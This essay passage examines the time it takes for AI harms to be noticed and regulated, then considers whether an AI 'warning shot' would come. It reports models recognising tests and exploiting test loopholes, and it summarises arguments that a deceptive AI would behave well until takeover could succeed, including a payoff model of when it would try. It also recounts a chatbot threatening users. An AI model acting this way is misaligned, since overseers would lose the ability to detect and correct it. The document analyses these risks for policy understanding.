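Much of what the public knows about AI harm comes from journalists. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest public collections, was inspired by the databases that helped make flying safer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the database's 962 incidents and 4,743 related reports as of March 2025. Air accident investigators examine each crash extensively, whereas the database's editors review news stories that people submit. Since 2023 the editors have also recorded official responses from the developers or users of the AI system, but only 5.8 percent of new incidents have one.

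A database built from press reports can't record harm before journalists report it, and it misses whatever they miss. A rise in entries may mean more harm or just more interest in AI. Richards and colleagues accept that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics, and they use the database mainly to study how companies and governments react to incidents.

The list of news stories can still show that a type of harm exists. One entry describes a chatbot for people with eating disorders that gave them dieting advice in 2023, more than two years before OpenAI published its mental health figures. A careful reader could have taken it as an early sign that chatbots can harm vulnerable people, but could not have learned from the list how common such cases were.

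### The evaluation gap

Tests before release could in principle eliminate the perception delay. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how an AI system performs in such tests and how it behaves in real use. The GPT-4o update is a small example, since problems emerged in use within a weekend even though it had passed its tests.

Rare problems take even longer to notice. OpenAI estimated that 0.01 percent of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 1,000 messages has about a 90 percent chance of containing no such messages. To compensate, OpenAI writes deliberately difficult test conversations, but it must first know which problem it is looking for.

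Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. More testing of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because if a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, further passes add little evidence about how it behaves in real use.

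Tests can also overstate what models can do. The work inside OpenAI and Google that Naam compared with METR's trend suggests that models are much less useful for real research than for tidy, checkable tasks. A regulator who relied on test scores might therefore overestimate how much a model can help a researcher and underestimate how much it could harm a lonely teenager, and no single correction would fix both mistakes.

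### Models inside companies

When a company uses its strongest model internally before releasing it, outsiders can't observe the model's effects. Even an invited inspector may not be able to tell them much. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR estimated that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

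METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers, which is a reasonable concern because publishing a faster way to build AI could itself be dangerous. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Outsiders still have to take much of the assessment on trust, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

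METR regularly measures AI capabilities, but its November 2026 update covers public models, so the 27-hour time horizon it reports may be out of date for the models companies were already using internally.

### Why is AI getting harder to measure?

In that update, Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The main reason is that the tests have become too easy for the models. If a model succeeds at almost every task, researchers can tell that its time horizon is long but not how long.

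METR had the same problem earlier in the year with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives the model's estimated horizon in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* as about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than 12 times the bottom. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they take about 13 months to grow that much. Cotra explains that METR's test set contained few very long tasks, and that researchers had often guessed how long a human would need for them instead of timing someone.

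Her own forecast illustrates the difficulty. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought that was much too low. In November, METR's best estimate for a public model was 27 hours, close to her original forecast. But METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so the comparison can't show which of her two judgements was better.

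Longer tasks are expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, and that their time alone could easily cost more than a million dollars. If task length had to keep up with a horizon that grows tenfold a year, the hours would also grow tenfold a year. Hiring more people would let more tasks be done at once, but measuring how long a person takes on a seven-week task would still take seven weeks, so the perception delay would grow as the technology speeds up.

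The other problem is that computers can't score many important kinds of work, and money can't fully solve it. In its update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged the results. They considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports, but rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from clearly below it a year earlier. That is progress, but a few expert opinions aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. These tasks include choosing what to research next, so the abilities that would most speed up AI development are among the hardest to track.

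### Dates and intervals

Attackers used many models with different release dates, so the intervals for cyberattacks start when the attacks or reports of them began to rise. For jobs, the date is that of the Stanford study, which was a credible sign of harm but did not establish the cause.

| Case | Date of release | Date reliably noticed | Interval | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and mental health | 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 27 October 2025 | 2 years 11 months | Deaths and lawsuits, then OpenAI's own data |
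| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April 2025 | 2 to 3 days | User feedback and OpenAI's monitoring |
| Jobs of young workers | 30 November 2022 (ChatGPT) | 26 August 2025 for a first signal; cause still disputed in March 2026 | 2 years 9 months for the signal; over 3 years for the cause | Payroll records |
| Cyberattacks in Japan | None; reports rose from July 2026 | 30 October 2026; role of AI not measured | About 4 months | Compulsory breach reports |
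| Cyberattacks in Britain | None; attacks rose from September 2026 | 24 November 2026 | 2 to 3 months | National Cyber Security Centre |

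## How long does it take to turn a known harm into an enforced rule?

California adopted its chatbot law twelve months after the Setzer lawsuit, which was unusually quick. The US Congress took about seven and a half years to pass a law against sexual deepfakes. The main duties in the EU's AI Act will start more than six and a half years after the European Commission proposed them.

The path from a harm to an enforced rule has five stages. Agenda-setting runs from the first public evidence of a harm, or the first official plan to deal with it, until lawmakers start drafting a law. Drafting lasts until someone formally proposes the law, and adoption until it is final. The transition lasts until the duties apply, and enforcement until the first penalty or conviction. The first three stages are mostly response delay, although agenda-setting can include some perception delay if people still disagree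 about the cause. The last two are delivery delay.

### Sexual deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording made with AI. In late 2017, a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. Journalists reported on the videos that December, and Reddit banned the videos two months later. The perception delay was close to zero because anyone who saw a video could see the harm, and nobody doubted its cause.

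Some states acted fairly soon. Virginia extended its law on sharing intimate images to cover fakes in July 2019, and California let victims sue from January 2020. By the time there was a federal law, almost every state had criminal laws on deepfakes, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

Congress took far longer to get to a serious bill on malicious deepfakes than to pass it. Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill in December 2018, but it never came to a vote. Making a convincing fake still took some skill, so lawmakers could regard the problem as rare. By 2023, "nudify" apps let anyone turn a photograph of a person into a fake nude within seconds. Fake nude pictures of girls at a Texas school spread in October 2023, and similar pictures of the singer Taylor Swift spread in January 2024. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced the TAKE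 IT DOWN Act in 2024, according to ABA Journal's *FTC warns companies to comply with Take It Down Act*. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, eleven months after its introduction.

The Act made it a crime, effective immediately, to publish such images, real or fake, without the person's consent. Platforms had a year to set up a system to remove an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. By Liu's test, the institutional lag ended in May 2025, when an enforceable obligation changed. A victim whose image stayed online would probably say it lasted until platforms had to remove images on request, up to a year later.

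James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, was arrested within weeks of it becoming law. He had harassed at least six women with real and AI-generated nude images, and had more than 100 AI models on his phone, according to the Justice Department's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He pleaded guilty on 7 April 2026, and that September a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reported. But he also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene images of children, which were already crimes, so his sentence doesn't show how much the Act added.

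Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026) summarises a report by the news site Court Watch, which described three successful prosecutions by July 2026. Each offender had targeted several women. Court Watch doubted that the Act would work as well against someone who makes a few pictures of one classmate or former girlfriend. Such cases are probably far more common, and each gives investigators less evidence.

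Enforcing the rule against websites outside the country takes longer still. In June 2026 US authorities seized two domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, this was the first seizure under the Act, which Trump had signed thirteen months earlier. Italian police had pointed the Americans to the site, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice.

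The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices the platforms, opened a website for complaints on 19 May 2026, the first day it could enforce the law (FTC, 2026). It had already written to Meta, TikTok, X and a dozen other companies about their duties, and it soon warned 12 nudify services that they appeared to be breaking the law. Each violation can cost up to $53,088. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited complaints, and no FTC lawsuit against a platform seems to have become public.

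A lack of lawsuits after half a year could mean that platforms are complying or that the FTC is slow. The share of requests that platforms meet within 48 hours would be much better evidence of compliance. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said in CyberScoop's *Here's how the FTC plans to enforce the Take It Down Act* that the agency had never done this kind of work and might lack the staff for it. She also expects platforms to delete nearly everything people report, including lawful posts, rather than risk a $53,000 fine over a disputed picture.

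The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers the publication of images rather than the tools that make them. Around the turn of 2026, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began posting what The Record describes as millions of nudified images. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) argues that the suit is a good one because Minnesota drafted the law badly. When legislators draft a law hastily, court challenges can use up the time they saved.

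The EU moved faster. It was already amending the AI Act for other reasons, so lawmakers added a ban on nudifier systems. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about a year after the Grok images began to spread but nine years after the first deepfakes. It covers systems built to make nudified images, and general systems that predictably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards. Systems already on the market are not exempt.

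### The EU AI Act

The AI Act did not begin with one harm. The Commission published its first AI strategy in April 2018 and a white paper with options for regulation in February 2020, then proposed the Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and put requirements on "high-risk" ones, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing.

OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, when national governments were within a week of agreeing on their own version of the text. A model that can write a poem or screen job applicants is hard to place in a list of uses, so in June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the general models behind products like ChatGPT. Negotiators reached a deal that December, and the Act, dated 13 June 2024, entered into force on 1 August.

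Lawmakers wrote the duties for developers of general-purpose models after the high-risk requirements, but the newer duties took effect first. Developers have had to comply since August 2025, two years and eight months after ChatGPT's release, although the Commission could not fine them for another year. The high-risk requirements were proposed in 2021 and due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them.

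This reversal happened mostly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. The Act requires these systems to be suitably accurate, for example, but a company needs to know how to measure accuracy and what documents to keep. Standards bodies write those details, and a company that follows an approved standard can presume that it complies. The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, but they missed its April 2025 deadline. The general-purpose duties relied instead on a code of practice, which independent experts finished in under a year.

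The Commission proposed the postponement on 19 November 2025, in an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Negotiators agreed on 7 May 2026, and the Parliament and the member states approved it in June, according to *EU AI Act*, an alert from the law firm Shumaker. The amendment came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It postponed the deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in products such as medical devices and toys by twelve months, to 2 August 2028. The EU took about 38 months to get from the original proposal to the Act, and fewer than eight to amend it.

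The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give two official reasons for the delay: standards and guidance were late, and member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities. They add that keeping the old date would have raised costs and put effective application of the rules at risk. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, an overview by the law firm Cooley, adds that companies would have had to demonstrate compliance without finished benchmarks. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, from the standards body Danish Standards, gives the same explanation.

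In July 2025, before the delay was agreed, academics and campaign groups signed EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) to protest against growing pressure to "stop the clock". AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* argues against the final deal. Employers, police forces and welfare offices already use these systems, so each month of postponement leaves the people affected without the promised protection for longer. The group also criticises the lack of a proper impact assessment. Its broadest worry is that if the EU reopens laws before they apply, companies can treat the transition as a second chance to weaken them.

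The standards were late, and rules that nobody knows how to follow would have protected people poorly. That supports delaying the rules, but it doesn't explain why the amendment also cut the information that companies must enter in a public database when they decide that their own system is not high-risk. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* predicts that companies will design and label products to fit the lighter legal category. If so, the database entries are one of the few ways for outsiders to catch them. Lawmakers made those entries less useful, though they rejected a Commission proposal to drop the registration duty altogether.

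The actual delay will often extend past the official deadline. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same design afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A significant design change ends this exemption. Developers change AI products often, so many products may lose the exemption soon, but a company with a stable product has a reason not to change it. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

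### California's SB 53

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, such as help with building biological weapons. California based it on forecasts rather than a known harm, so its timeline starts in September 2023, when state senator Scott Wiener published an outline of his plan. He introduced a bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and, from 2026, to hire outside auditors. Both houses passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were.

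Newsom also turned to a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more transparency. Wiener then based a smaller bill, SB 53, on their advice, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) calls SB 53 a pared-back successor to the vetoed bill. Large developers must publish how they plan to deal with catastrophic risks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that they must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

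Most of these duties applied from 1 January 2026, after a transition of only three months. A company can write and publish a safety plan in that time, and several already had one. Preparing for outside audits would have taken longer. Because of the veto, California's law came about a year later and without the stronger parts of the bill, but it also met less resistance from the industry.

According to McGuireWoods (2025), only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the state will publish its first summary of incident reports in 2027. It isn't clear that the attorney general has brought any case so far. Until the summary appears, outsiders have little way of knowing whether any violations have occurred.

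### Where does the time go?

The slowest stage differed from case to case. For deepfakes, it was agenda-setting, which took about six and a half years. If Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in a day, victims would have been protected only eleven months sooner. For SB 53, the slowest stage was adoption, because of the veto. Adoption was also the slowest stage for the AI Act's high-risk duties, until the postponement extended the transition from about 26 months to 42 and made it the slowest.

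How long a transition takes seems to depend mainly on what the rule requires. A ban on publishing fake nude pictures needs no preparation. Companies took three months to publish a safety plan and a year to set up a removal system. Requirements that rely on standards that haven't been written yet take as long as the standards do. Passing the law sooner doesn't shorten that wait, but a legislature could start work on the standards earlier or choose duties that don't need them.

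These times are fairly ordinary compared with those for the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs in 1974, but governments began formal talks on the treaty only in December 1986, twelve years later. They then agreed in nine months, much faster than the AI Act's negotiators did. The first limits applied in July 1989, 22 months after the agreement, and rich countries ended nearly all CFC production by 1996.

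The more important difference is how much AI changes during the delay. The EU postponed its rules for stand-alone systems by sixteen months. If AI time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow about 22-fold in that time.

That number overstates the harm from delaying some of these rules. An unfair credit-scoring system harms roughly as many people as banks use it on, whether or not the best models can do longer tasks. The number is more relevant to AI agents that can do a recruiter's whole job. Such agents may be common by December 2027, but were barely imaginable when the Commission wrote its proposal.

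### Does AI policy swing?

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training and safety tests. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Europe adopted strict rules in 2024 and loosened some of them in 2026. Both cases look like the swings that delayed feedback caused in the car dealer's inventory.

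Delay theory predicts that officials who forget the supply line, meaning the rules already under way but not yet in effect, will adopt too many rules and then pull back once they see the combined effect. A change of direction alone doesn't confirm this, because an election can produce one without anyone learning anything about the harm or the rules.

The election explains the American case much better. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's AI order in July 2024, nine months after he signed it, while agencies were still carrying it out. Republicans said the order hindered innovation, but there had been almost no time to observe an effect. Trump repealed it on inauguration day, and it would almost certainly have survived if Kamala Harris had won. The government did not reject all AI rules, since Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act four months later.

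Europe is harder to judge. The high-risk requirements had never applied, so they could not have overcorrected. However, companies had started paying to prepare for them, and the European Union cites a heavier burden than expected. That is real feedback, but it concerns the cost of the rules rather than a fall in harm below the level Europeans would accept. The feedback suggests that lawmakers misjudged their own delivery delay and corrected the mistake with less than a week to spare.

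Europe also changed course earlier than we would expect if the delay had caused the swing. In the simple delay equation, a full cycle at the threshold takes four times the delay, so a correction changes direction after twice the delay. With a delay of about six and a half years from proposal to application, that would be every thirteen years, but Europe changed course after two. Officials who react to forecasts can change course sooner, so the timing is some evidence against a delay-driven swing, but not proof.

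Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to “simplify” tech laws will roll back our rights* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, the growing lobbying presence of technology companies in Brussels, where Amazon alone spent €7 million in a year. Amnesty International's *EU*, a joint appeal to reject the amendment, places the amendment in a worldwide trend towards deregulation. But spending doesn't show how much influence the companies had, and they also lobbied hard before 2024, when the strict version passed. The politics changed after that, as the European elections of June 2024 moved the Parliament to the right and worry about Europe's competitiveness grew.

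The late standards would probably have forced some postponement under any majority. Lobbying and the new politics better explain the changes unrelated to standards, such as the thinner public database. The same lawmakers also banned nudifiers, so the amendment didn't only weaken the rules.

Neither case is therefore good evidence that delay makes AI policy oscillate, and two changes of direction would be too few to establish a cycle anyway. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is in force, so it may offer a fairer test in a few years. If platforms delete many lawful posts and Congress responds by weakening the law too much, that would look like real oscillation.

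Delay still matters to the political explanation, because a slow rule leaves more time for political change before it applies. A US presidential term lasts 48 months. If a rule with a three-month transition passes at a random time, there is about a 6 percent chance that a new term begins before the rule applies. With a 42-month transition, the chance is about 88 percent. Not every new term brings a new policy, but opponents of a slow rule can reasonably hope to win a later vote on it.

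### Intervals by stage

If a stage is unfinished, its interval runs to December 2026. If nobody recorded when drafting began, the agenda-setting interval includes drafting time. The adoption interval for SB 53 includes the time spent on the earlier bill that was vetoed. For the duties on general-purpose models, the count starts at ChatGPT's release.

| Rule | Agenda-setting | Drafting | Adoption | Transition | Enforcement |
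|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | 22 months | 14 months | 38 months | 42 months (originally 26) | Not begun |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | 6 months | Included | 12 months | 14 months | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| AI Act, nudifier ban | About 8 years | Included | Under 8 months | 5 months | Began 2 December 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, individuals | 6½ years | Included | 11 months | None | 11 months to first conviction |
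| TAKE IT DOWN Act, platforms | 6½ years | Included | 11 months | 12 months | No known penalty after 6 months |
| SB 53 | 5 months | Included | 20 months | 3 months | No known penalty after 11 months |
| Montreal Protocol, CFCs | 12½ years | Included | 9 months | 22 months to first limits | Left to each country |

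## Would a clear warning come, and would people act on it in time?

Congress began working seriously on sexual deepfakes only after fake nude pictures had spread through a school. Many people expect that a limited AI disaster will likewise shock governments into action before a worse one. AI researchers call such a disaster a warning shot. It can help only if it happens while there is still time to respond and people recognise what it is a warning of. Some writers doubt that it will happen, and others expect it to happen but change very little.

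### Smoke under the door

*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) starts with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time. In five of eight groups of three, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. A student sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 percent of the time. Yudkowsky thinks this happens because nobody wants to look frightened, so everyone tries to look calm while checking how the others are reacting, and sees only calm people.

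A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, because most alarms are false. But everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky expects no such alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person. He expects that each sign that AGI is close will be open to argument, and that people will keep waiting for a better one.

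Part of Yudkowsky's case is that even the people closest to an invention misjudge how near it is. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he ran one. At an AI conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of experts to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. Most of them thought AGI was far off. After a silence, two of them tentatively offered answers. One answer was a score of 80 to 90 percent on a language test where the best systems scored 50 to 60 percent. Within months, a new paper reported about 70 percent.

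Milestones are also hard to interpret. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that computers had improved, but also that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. A sceptic can explain away almost any achievement in this way. Some researchers said they would believe AGI was near when they could see how to build it, but by then it will be almost too late to prepare.

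Yudkowsky predicted that people would never, before the end, be able to call AGI imminent without fear of looking foolish. That now looks too strong, since by the end of 2026 a British prime minister was warning that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. People can evidently say such things in public, though they still disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky's argument is also mainly about knowing when AGI will arrive, whereas a warning shot is evidence about whether AI systems would do serious harm. Either question could have a clear answer while the other remained uncertain.

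### A system that waits until it can win

The most dangerous systems might give no sign of danger. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that an AI capable of taking control from humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first. If it wanted control, it would have a reason to behave well while people could still switch it off, so its record would look safe until it was able to succeed.

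Yudkowsky and Soares add that danger may not grow in proportion to ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. Any disaster that people survive would come from a system much weaker than a superintelligence, and they might draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, companies might argue that they had to build better AI quickly to defend against pandemics.

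How long a deceptive system would wait depends on what it expects to gain by waiting. Suppose it values taking control at 1, getting caught at 0 and continuing to behave at $b$. If its chance of success is $p$, it makes an attempt only when

$$p > b$$

A system with $b = 0.9$ would wait until it had at least a 90 percent chance of success, so people would see a failed attempt at most one time in ten. A system with $b = 0.05$ would try as soon as its chance passed 5 percent, and at those odds 19 out of 20 attempts would fail in public view.

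Developers replace their models every few months and change the models' goals in training, so a system with unusual goals has less to gain by waiting to act on them. Models are also much better at some tasks than others, so one might overestimate its chances and fail visibly. But if a model expected its successors to share its goals, it could leave the attempt to them. The argument that no warning would come is strongest for a system that is patient, judges its own abilities well and has goals that survive retraining. Nobody knows whether developers will build such a system, and an absence of visible incidents would be weak evidence that they had not.

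### COVID-19 and the ozone hole

Soares (2022) thinks, in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, that even a clear warning would probably achieve little. His example is COVID-19. Governments should have taken it as a warning about future pandemics, including ones that start in a laboratory, but the world's response fell well short of what those risks call for.

The book's supplement develops the example by discussing gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Researchers still disagree about whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a remote chance that it did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since few scientists do them and the benefits so far have been negligible. In August 2025 this research continued largely unrestricted around the world, although the US government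 seemed inclined to stop funding it. The subject had also become more political since the pandemic, which may have made a ban harder.

One reader replied online to Soares that COVID-19 is not enough reason to expect failure with AI. How governments respond also depends on how sudden the harm is, whether it makes a good political story, and who advises the people in power. Governments have also managed some things that look harder than banning a few experiments. For example, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them.

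A small study supports Soares. James, Dharmadhikari and Leklem examined 21 biosecurity events for a weekend hackathon and found that people usually recognised the warnings but rarely turned them into binding rules. This is weak evidence, because the project was short and they chose the events themselves, but it is consistent with the gain-of-function case.

COVID-19 is an awkward test, though, because people never agreed on where it came from, so the sequence from capability to changed behaviour stopped at agreement on the cause. With the ozone hole, that step was mostly done in advance. When British scientists reported the hole, others could test it against Molina and Rowland's eleven-year-old theory, and governments soon agreed on a treaty. Without that theory, people might have argued for a long time about whether the weather had caused the hole.

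People also need to understand a system well enough to learn from its failure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI failures with the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts on the ground in January 1967. NASA's engineers knew every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe. They then redesigned the cabin, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, according to the supplement, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding what caused it.

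### One event, two conclusions

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that threatened some of its users. It could not carry out the threats, and many people found them funny. The writer known as Gwern concluded from this reaction that "a 'warning shot' is a conclusion, not a fact or observation." By definition, nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people can disagree about whether the Sydney incident was a narrow escape or a minor bug that Microsoft soon patched.

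Probability theory shows how two people can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same incident. Suppose both start with a 10 percent belief that advanced AI will be very dangerous, and then a chatbot threatens someone. They agree that such a threat was 50 percent likely if AI is dangerous. The first person thinks it was 40 percent likely even if AI is safe, because chatbots say all sorts of odd things, so her belief rises only to 12 percent. The second thinks it was 5 percent likely if AI is safe, so his belief rises to 53 percent.

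Whether an event is a clear warning depends on how surprising it would be if AI were safe, and people rarely write that down beforehand. If they judge it only afterwards, sceptics can decide the event was always to be expected while worried people decide it was astonishing.

Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and his colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked the sceptics how possible future events would change their estimates. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe that threatens humanity's existence at about 0.1 percent. They expected to raise it to 1 percent if evaluators found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. They expected a smaller increase, to 0.25 percent, if a series of AI failures killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage, though people may misjudge how they would react to a real disaster.

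Holly Elmore, founder of the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks the effect of a warning depends mostly on what people understand before the event. She imagines an AI that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. Elmore thinks a warning works if it immediately shocks people who already know enough to see what the event means. ChatGPT had this effect on her because she knew linguistics and had thought computers were a long way from talking like that. She left her job and founded PauseAI US within months.

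*Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes a similar list of conditions. The event should come early enough to allow a response, make a strong impression, happen suddenly rather than gradually, and be unexpected. The last condition conflicts with Elmore's advice to prepare people, since a public that has heard the prediction many times may not react when it comes true. The event itself probably has to surprise people, but they should already understand what it means.

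### Would a disaster slow a race?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (David Tan, 2026; first drafted in 2025) presents a model in which rival developers keep racing even when everyone understands the warning.

Two rivals can each deploy AGI. The prize is worth $V$, deployment costs $I$, and the probability that it goes safely is $\pi$. If it goes wrong, each rival suffers a loss of $D$, whichever of them caused it. In the simplest version the winner takes the whole prize, so the payoffs for leading and following are

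$$L = \pi V - (1-\pi)D - I \qquad\qquad F = -(1-\pi)D$$

Leading is better than following if $L > F$. The catastrophe appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$V > \frac{I}{\pi}$$

However large $D$ is, it does not affect the decision. A developer with no rival would deploy only if $L$ were above zero, which requires a much larger prize:

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

Between these two thresholds, each rival deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

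In the table below, $I$ is 10, while $D$ starts at 100 and $\pi$ at 80 percent. The numbers are invented, but the thresholds follow from Tan's payoffs.

| What the rivals believe | Smallest prize worth racing for | Smallest prize worth deploying for without a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Before any warning | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| A catastrophe would be twice as costly | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| Deployment is only 60 percent safe | 16.7 | 83.3 |
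| My system is 80 percent safe, my rival's 75 percent | 6.3 | 37.5 |
| The same, and a catastrophe would be twice as costly | 0 | 62.5 |

A warning that doubles the expected damage does not change the race between developers. It can even speed up the race if each developer thinks its own system is safer, because deploying first then looks like a way to prevent a rival's accident. This is a realistic worry, since several AI companies were founded by people who thought they would be more careful than the existing companies.

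Only the size of a catastrophe cancels out. If a warning persuades both rivals that their systems are less likely to work safely, the minimum prize that makes racing worthwhile goes up. In the example, it rises by a third but is still far below the level that would make deployment sensible.

Tan's conclusion depends on the payoff for following, which includes the risk of catastrophe because Tan assumes that if one developer holds back, the other will immediately deploy just as dangerously. A follower would no longer face that risk if both developers could hold back and check that the other was doing so. Tan cites a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which models the choice before a race begins and finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the benefit of winning. The two models differ mainly on whether it is already too late to stop the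 race from starting.

The assumption that the loser gets nothing is also extreme. If the loser kept a share $S$ of the prize, the racing threshold would become $I/(\pi(1-2S))$. With $S$ at 40 percent, the threshold in the example would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which deployment is worthwhile for both rivals together. AI companies currently share a market, so the real threshold may be higher than in the simple version, at least until one of them is close to AGI.

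Tan concludes that a warning shot will work only if it leads governments to change these payoffs, for example by making developers put up money that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, or by sharing out the prize. A voluntary pause by companies would not change them. The model can't show how real developers will behave, but it gives a good reason to check after a disaster whether deploying first has become less attractive, rather than rely on developers' statements.

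### Do people wait for alarms?

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021) accepts that people underreact to danger when others are watching, but doubts that alarms are what makes them act. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment with a fire alarm also ringing, the person who was alone got up to investigate, while the people surrounded by calm actors stayed in their seats. When a Woolworths store caught fire in 1979, ten people died, all of them in the restaurant, reportedly because some customers wanted to finish their meals, though Grace is unsure how well supported that explanation is.

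She thinks concern normally grows gradually. Evidence builds up, people discuss it, and a few risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for the next few. People stopped believing that the world was flat without a single shocking event. An alarm can help by giving people a reason to act that doesn't rest on their own judgement, since "the alarm is ringing" is easier to defend than "I think I smell smoke".

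Grace's account fits the history of AI policy better than the image of people paralysed in a smoky room. Concern has risen considerably since 2017 without any single event that convinced everyone. But she admits that this gradual process isn't obviously adequate. If opinion takes two years to shift, people's views will be about much weaker systems than the ones they face by then.

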